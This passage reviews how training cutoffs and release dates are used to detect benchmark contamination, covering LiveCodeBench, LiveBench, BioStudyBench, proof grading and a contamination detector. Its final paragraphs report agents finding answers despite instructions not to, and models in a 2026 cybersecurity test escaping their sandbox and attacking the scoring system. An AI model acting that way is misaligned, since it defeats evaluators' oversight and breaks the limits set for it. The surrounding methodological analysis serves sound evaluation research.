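Errors in the stated cutoff mostly make contamination harder to detect in the 2023 study. If the true cutoff is later than the stated one, the "unseen" group includes some problems the model saw in training, and if it is earlier, the "seen" group includes some it did not see. Either error makes the two groups more alike and shrinks the drop in performance between them. The risk is greater for anyone who uses a cutoff to certify that a test is clean, because a late addition to the training data raises the score undetected.

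### Old ideas in new problems

A problem can be new and still closely resemble something the model has trained on. Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data for 76% of the 468 problems in a standard Codeforces test set. That figure includes problems from before and after the cutoff, so we can't infer from it how many post-cutoff problems have such a duplicate.

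The researchers call the figure a lower bound, partly because their AI judge missed 30.4% of the Codeforces pairs in which one task subsumes the other. But the judge also accepted up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs. It checked up to 100 candidates from each of five datasets for every problem, so even rare mistakes could give many problems a false duplicate. A second, stricter model rechecked the matches to reduce these errors. When the researchers counted only the closest match to each problem, 28.4% of problems had a duplicate.

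Duplicates of this kind can weaken the before-and-after comparison by raising scores on both sides of the cutoff. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on either exact copies or semantic duplicates of half the exercises in MBPP, a set of short Python problems. Exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 percentage points on that half and 2.4 on the other half. Semantic duplicates raised it by 8.7 points on the first half and 7.2 on the other. A cutoff comparison would easily detect the first effect but mostly miss the second, because accuracy on unseen problems rose almost as much.

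One could argue that this is just learning, since human contestants also practise on old problems and reuse the methods, and that a post-cutoff date still guarantees the model has not seen the particular problem with its solution. Some evidence also suggests that resemblance did not help GPT-4 much. Easier Codeforces problems are more likely to have a duplicate in the Olmo 3 data, yet GPT-4's pass rate fell most on the easier problems. This is only a hint, because Olmo 3 and GPT-4 trained on different data.

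### When there is no drop

*Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) shows why a steady score across the training cutoff does not prove that a benchmark is clean.

One study started with 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted on arXiv, a public archive, between May 2023 and June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from these papers into questions that need more than five steps of reasoning, and 1,643 questions remained after checks by another model and by people. The researchers tested eight models, two from each of four families, with cutoffs from October 2023 to January 2025. Accuracy rose after the cutoffs by an average of 2.19 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78), though one might expect it to fall because web-scale training data commonly includes arXiv papers.

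Most of the rise came from physics, where all eight models improved, by 3.6 points on average. That leaves an average rise of about 0.8 points for mathematics. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 16 combinations of model and subject as independent, although all the models answered the same questions and would all improve if the later questions happened to be easier.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues then made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing important terms from abstracts of the same kind of papers. On 400 papers from their own collection, accuracy fell after the cutoff by 0.7 points for o4-mini, 2.3 for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 1.5 for Llama-4-Scout. On papers from an earlier benchmark called RealMath, three other models fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points. The team scored all six models in three ways, and 17 of the 18 comparisons showed a drop. However, some of the drops are tiny,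 and recent abstracts may be harder for a model because they use terminology newer than its training data.

Rewording had a similar effect on existing questions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear drop on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of dated contest problems. After o4-mini rewrote 400 of the problems so that the same solutions still worked, the clear drop disappeared. Rewording had a less consistent effect on multiple-choice questions about events listed on Wikipedia. It turned GPT-4's drop of 1.0 point into a rise of 2.8, but GPT-4o-mini still dropped by 5.0 points, compared with 7.6 before.

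To see why the wording matters, the researchers used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to a particular answer. They took 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo2-7B-Instruct, an open model, and mixed them into a sample of 10,000 training documents. The source paper ranked first for 31 of the 40 papers (77.5%) when the questions were fill-in-the-blank, and for seven (17.5%) when o4-mini wrote the questions.

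Zhang, Dev and colleagues take this as evidence that rewriting makes it harder for a model to connect a question with its source. The result fits that explanation, but a fill-in-the-blank question copies most of an abstract word for word, so its source might rank first because of the shared text alone. They acknowledge that 40 papers is a small sample and that they can't explain the rise in accuracy. They suggest that arXiv may now have more trivial papers, which would make recent questions easier and could hide a real drop in accuracy. Rewriting might also change how hard a contest problem is, even when the solution stays the same.

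They state explicitly that the lack of a drop does not mean there was no contamination. It could not mean that for the 40 papers, because the model had certainly trained on them.

The effect of exposure to test questions can also fade during training. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, put five copies of test questions into the first 2 billion tokens (words or word pieces) of a 25-billion-token training run. The questions inflated scores at first, but the inflation could be close to zero by the end of the run.

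A test may also simply be too small to find anything. Shihab and colleagues give an approximate formula for the smallest share of contaminated questions that a test would detect 80% of the time:

$$\alpha_{\min}\approx\frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of questions, and $e$ is the gap between a model's average scores on seen and unseen questions, divided by the standard deviation on unseen ones. With $e=0.5$ and $m=400$, about a quarter of the questions would have to be contaminated. The formula is only a rough guide, because it assumes plenty of clean questions for comparison and the authors found it unreliable for small tests.

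*ORQA* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge, shows how easily this comparison can fail when there are few post-cutoff questions. Fourteen of 15 models did at least as well on post-cutoff questions as on pre-cutoff ones, and the paper concluded that contamination from pre-training was unlikely to explain the scores. But it had only three post-cutoff questions for GPT-5.4. With so few, the formula requires a gap of at least 1.4 standard deviations, even if every older question was contaminated. For a model that gets half of unseen questions right, that is about 72 percentage points, but contamination could raise its score by at most 50. The paper does warn that the newest models' samples are small and calls the check "directional".

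*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports a similar result but interprets it more cautiously. GPT-4.1 scored 0.744 on the earlier periods and 0.728 on the later ones, a difference well within chance. The paper does not call its benchmark free of contamination, because the earlier and later periods also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in difficulty.

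## Benchmarks built on release dates and training cutoffs

Roberts and colleagues conclude by advising benchmark builders to release questions in stages over a long period rather than all at once. Anyone could then repeat the before-and-after comparison on later models.

Most benchmarks that now use dates skip the comparison and score a model only on items from after its cutoff.

Only some of this work grew out of the 2023 study. LiveBench clearly did, since its first three authors, Colin White, Samuel Dooley and Manley Roberts, also worked on that study. LiveCodeBench seems more likely to have been developed independently. In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) describe Huang and colleagues' Codeforces study as concurrent work and cite Roberts and colleagues only in a list of papers on contamination. But they also thank Horace He for feedback, and his Codeforces test of GPT-4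 was a starting point for Roberts and colleagues, so both projects may have drawn on his work.

### LiveCodeBench

Jain and colleagues collect problems from contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. They leave out problems with images and problems that accept several correct answers, which a program can't mark by comparing outputs. They date each remaining problem by its contest. By May 2024 they had 511 problems from 13 months. AtCoder supplied 267, LeetCode 235 and Codeforces, where most problems were too hard for the models of the time, only nine.

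To score a model, they take its training cutoff, or its release date if the developer has published no cutoff, and keep only the problems with later dates. The model writes ten Python programs for each problem. If $W$ is the set of problems in the window, the score is

$$\text{Pass@1}=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{p\in W}\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{program } k \text{ passes every test for } p\big]$$

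Unlike the pass rate in the 2023 study, this gives no partial credit.

Because the set also includes older problems, it can still show a drop in scores after a model's cutoff. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, released in September 2023, did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023. GPT-4o's score fell on problems from November 2023 onwards, the cutoff Jain and colleagues give for it. DeepSeek's base model fell most steeply, from about 60% on LeetCode problems from May to about 0% on those from September. Since the base model had not been instruction-tuned, this suggests the contamination came from pre-training.

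GPT-4-Turbo, whose April 2023 cutoff comes before every problem in the set, showed no comparable fall, which suggests that LeetCode problems did not simply become harder that autumn.

The drops were mostly confined to LeetCode. On AtCoder, scores stayed fairly level over the same months. A cutoff falls on the same day for every website, so if the models had merely been worse at recent problems in general, AtCoder scores should have fallen too. The likeliest explanation is that the training data contained many LeetCode problems with solutions and few from AtCoder. It follows that a level score on one site says little about contamination from another. (Nor does it prove that the first site is clean, as *Test of Time* showed.)

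Restricting the window also showed that some models were weaker than older tests had suggested. DeepSeek's smallest instruction-tuned model scored 59.8% on HumanEval+, a static set of short Python exercises, but 26.3% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. Many other fine-tuned open models showed a similar gap. Jain and colleagues suspect that these models overfit to HumanEval. Contest problems are harder, which could account for part of the gap, but the closed models scored about equally on both sets of problems.

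### LiveBench

LiveCodeBench keeps its old problems and filters them by date, while LiveBench replaces its questions. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) covers mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, instruction following and data analysis. According to Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*, the material comes from recent mathematics competitions, arXiv papers, news articles, film synopses and datasets. Some tasks are harder versions of tasks in older benchmarks, so a new question can have a familiar format.

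Steel.dev describes monthly updates to LiveBench. Inspect Evals' *LiveBench*, an implementation in a UK government library of AI tests, describes a complete refresh every six months. Both can be true if each update replaces only some of the questions. The LiveBench team also delays publishing the newest questions, which keeps them off the web while they are in use.

Every LiveBench question has an objective answer that a program can check. Many other frequently updated benchmarks rely on people or language models to judge the answers, and White and colleagues argue that these judges can be biased and can fail on hard questions. But LiveBench can't test anything without a checkable answer, such as the quality of an essay.

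LiveBench's subtitle originally described the benchmark as "Contamination-Free", but the ICLR 2025 version uses "Contamination-Limited", a more modest claim about what fresh questions achieve.

### Where the two benchmarks stand in late 2026

LiveCodeBench has largely stopped being updated. systems-analysis.ru reports that on July 10, 2026, the latest public release was still version 6, with 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. On September 1, 2026, *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a leaderboard run by the model-testing company Vals AI, had Claude Fable 5.1 in first place with 90.52%. Vals AI has since archived the leaderboard and no longer tests new models on it because scores have saturated.

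Researchers still build on the design. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny et al., 2026) extends it from Python to other programming languages. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compares techniques for improving AI-written code, and takes its post-cutoff problems from *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a separate benchmark of harder contest problems. On HumanEval+, almost every technique made the strongest models' programs less correct, in one case by 9.94 percentage points. On contests held after every model's cutoff, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error. Kadam concludes that much of the loss was specific to HumanEval+, which is probably contaminated and has scores close to the maximum.

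LiveBench is also still available through Inspect Evals. When LiveBench launched, no model reached 70%. The newest release listed on Steel.dev's page is from April 25, 2025, but that page is run by a third party and may be out of date.

### Admitting only new studies

Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) built *BioStudyBench* to test whether AI agents can reproduce the findings of biomedical papers from public data. The latest training cutoff among the eight models they tested was June 2026, so they accepted only papers that first became public between July and September. They dated each paper by its earliest appearance anywhere and excluded 95 candidates with earlier preprints, which a rule based on journal dates would have admitted.

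Filtering 404,019 records from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, left 25 tasks. Most records were excluded because they were not studies of existing public data with a single finding to score.

A model can sometimes guess a paper's result even if the paper was published after its training cutoff. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions from 2,131 such papers. It reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, yet it matched the direction and statistical significance of 83% of those that were not null results. The team therefore excluded questions whose findings GPT-6 Sol had predicted, and also ran every model on the final tasks without data or tools. Models still passed 24% to 51% of the tasks, compared with 56% to 95% when they had data and tools. This increase is a better measure of what the analysis contributed than the final score.

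### Auditing a set of graded proofs

The training cutoff can also be used to check an existing benchmark. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts mark three models' proofs out of 7, using 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 2.73 on the 116 problems from before its January 2025 cutoff and 1.72 on the 29 from after it. The paper reports the difference as a 14.4% improvement on pre-cutoff problems, meaning 14.4% of the full 7 marks.

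Part of that gap comes from the mix of competitions. The pre-cutoff set has 36 problems from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates on which Gemini scored relatively well, and the post-cutoff set has none. Excluding the Putnam reduces the gap from 1.01 marks to about 0.80. Also excluding the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) reduces it to about 0.45, so the result depends heavily on six EGMO problems from 2025.

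| Competition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia Pacific olympiad | −0.53 | −0.93 | +0.93 |
| EGMO | +2.12 | −1.46 | +0.91 |
| International olympiad | +0.72 | +1.25 | +0.75 |
| Putnam | no later problems | +0.33 | −0.79 |
| US team selection test | +0.92 | +0.42 | −0.42 |
| US olympiad | +0.44 | −0.28 | +1.11 |
| All problems | +1.01 | +0.44 | +0.40 |

The table shows each model's average mark before its cutoff minus its average after it, so a positive number is a post-cutoff drop. Only the International olympiad has a clear drop for all three models. On the six EGMO problems from 2025, Gemini averaged 1.0 and OpenAI's o3 averaged 5.17. The problems were new to both models, so contamination can't explain that difference. Differences between individual problems could easily produce the smaller gaps in the table. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty may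 play a part. They recommend comparing the models on the 29 problems from 2025, which come after all three cutoffs.

### Checking another detector

A third use is to test a different method of finding contamination. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, propose CoDeC, which measures how well a model predicts an item's text, first alone and then after another item from the same dataset. The extra item normally helps, because it shows the model the dataset's style and format. If the model trained on the dataset, it already knows these, and the extra text tends to disrupt what it has memorized. For a dataset of $N$ items,

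$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\log P(x_i \mid \text{another item}) < \log P(x_i)\big]$$

where $P$ is the probability the model gives to the text, averaged over its words on the log scale. A score of 80% or more suggests contamination, and unseen datasets usually score below 60%.

For models with public training data, Zawalski and colleagues could check CoDeC's scores against what the models had been trained on, and CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets almost perfectly. For models with private training data, they used dates instead. They split the years of an annual mathematics competition into earlier and later groups for each of six models. The median CoDeC score was 5 to 15 percentage points lower for the later years, and the difference was statistically significant for every model.

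The fall is in the expected direction, but it is small compared with the usual gap between seen and unseen datasets. Some labels also look wrong. Meta states a December 2023 cutoff for Llama 3.1, but the split puts that model's 2023 problems in the later group. Any mistake in the dates also affects the validation of a detector tested on these labels.

### The cost of staying recent

As new models are trained with later cutoffs, fewer of a benchmark's problems postdate them. Gemini 3.8 Flash, third on Vals AI's leaderboard with 89.48%, has a March 2026 cutoff, 11 months after the last problem in LiveCodeBench's version 6. None of the problems postdate that cutoff, so for this model LiveCodeBench is an ordinary public benchmark. The model's high score may well reflect skill, but the release dates are no longer evidence of that. BioStudyBench will have the same problem when the cutoffs of the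 models it tests pass September 2026, though Li and colleagues can rerun their pipeline on newer papers.

When a model's training cutoff is very recent, only a few months of items were released after it, and small sets give noisy scores. If each item is scored pass or fail, the standard error of a score on $n$ items is at most $50/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points.

| Test set | Items | Largest standard error |
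|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, May 2023 to May 2024 | 511 | 2.2 points |
| LiveCodeBench, from September 2023 | 349 | 2.7 points |
| Three months of LiveCodeBench at its 2024 rate | about 118 | 4.6 points |
| BioStudyBench | 25 | 10 points |

Jain and colleagues estimated the variation for their 349 problems at 1 to 1.5 points by repeatedly drawing sets of 349 from the 511. This is probably too low, because any two sets would share many problems if they were drawn without replacement. For a model that solves a quarter of the problems, treating the 349 as a sample from all possible contest problems gives a standard error of up to 2.3 points.

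Comparisons between models are less noisy than the table suggests, because the models answer the same questions. Even so, the top models' scores on BioStudyBench are too close to rank them. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash each passed 94.7% of their runs and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 93.3%, a difference of one run in 75.

Ranking several models requires a common window that starts after the latest of their cutoffs. In BioStudyBench, Qwen3.8 27B has the earliest cutoff, September 2025, and could have been tested on nine more months of papers if it had been evaluated alone. Those papers were excluded for every model because Claude Opus 5.5 has a June 2026 cutoff. Giving each model its own window would keep more items, but then a model could rank higher just because its questions were easier.

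Jain and colleagues proposed adding more contest sites and a private test set to keep the window large. Later training cutoffs don't shrink a private set in the same way, but outsiders can't inspect its questions.

### Finding the answers during the test

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) point out in *Benchmark Contamination* that publishing a benchmark after a model's training cutoff gives no protection if the model can search the web during the test and find the answers there. They add that a private test set loses its protection as soon as someone puts it online.

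Ziwen Han and colleagues at Scale AI measured the effect in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). On three well-known benchmarks, their search agents found the dataset, with its answers, on the hosting site Hugging Face for about 3% of questions. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. Because so few questions were affected, the overall score would change by less than a percentage point. The share of affected questions could be much higher for a benchmark whose answers are easier to find, and blocking one site leaves copies on other sites accessible.

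Telling an agent not to look up the answer is a weak safeguard. Li and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark whose agents retrieved the correct conclusion "even when instructed not to". In BioStudyBench, they disabled general web search, blocked the target papers, and let the agent use only approved data sites and search tools that return records from before its cutoff. They also had to recheck the dates, because some databases fill in January 1 when part of a date is missing.

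Since this kind of contamination depends on what an agent did in a particular run, Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to review the transcripts and report what they find alongside each score. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and broke into outside systems. OpenAI first said the breach had reached an answer key, but independent investigators found that the attack targeted the scoring system.
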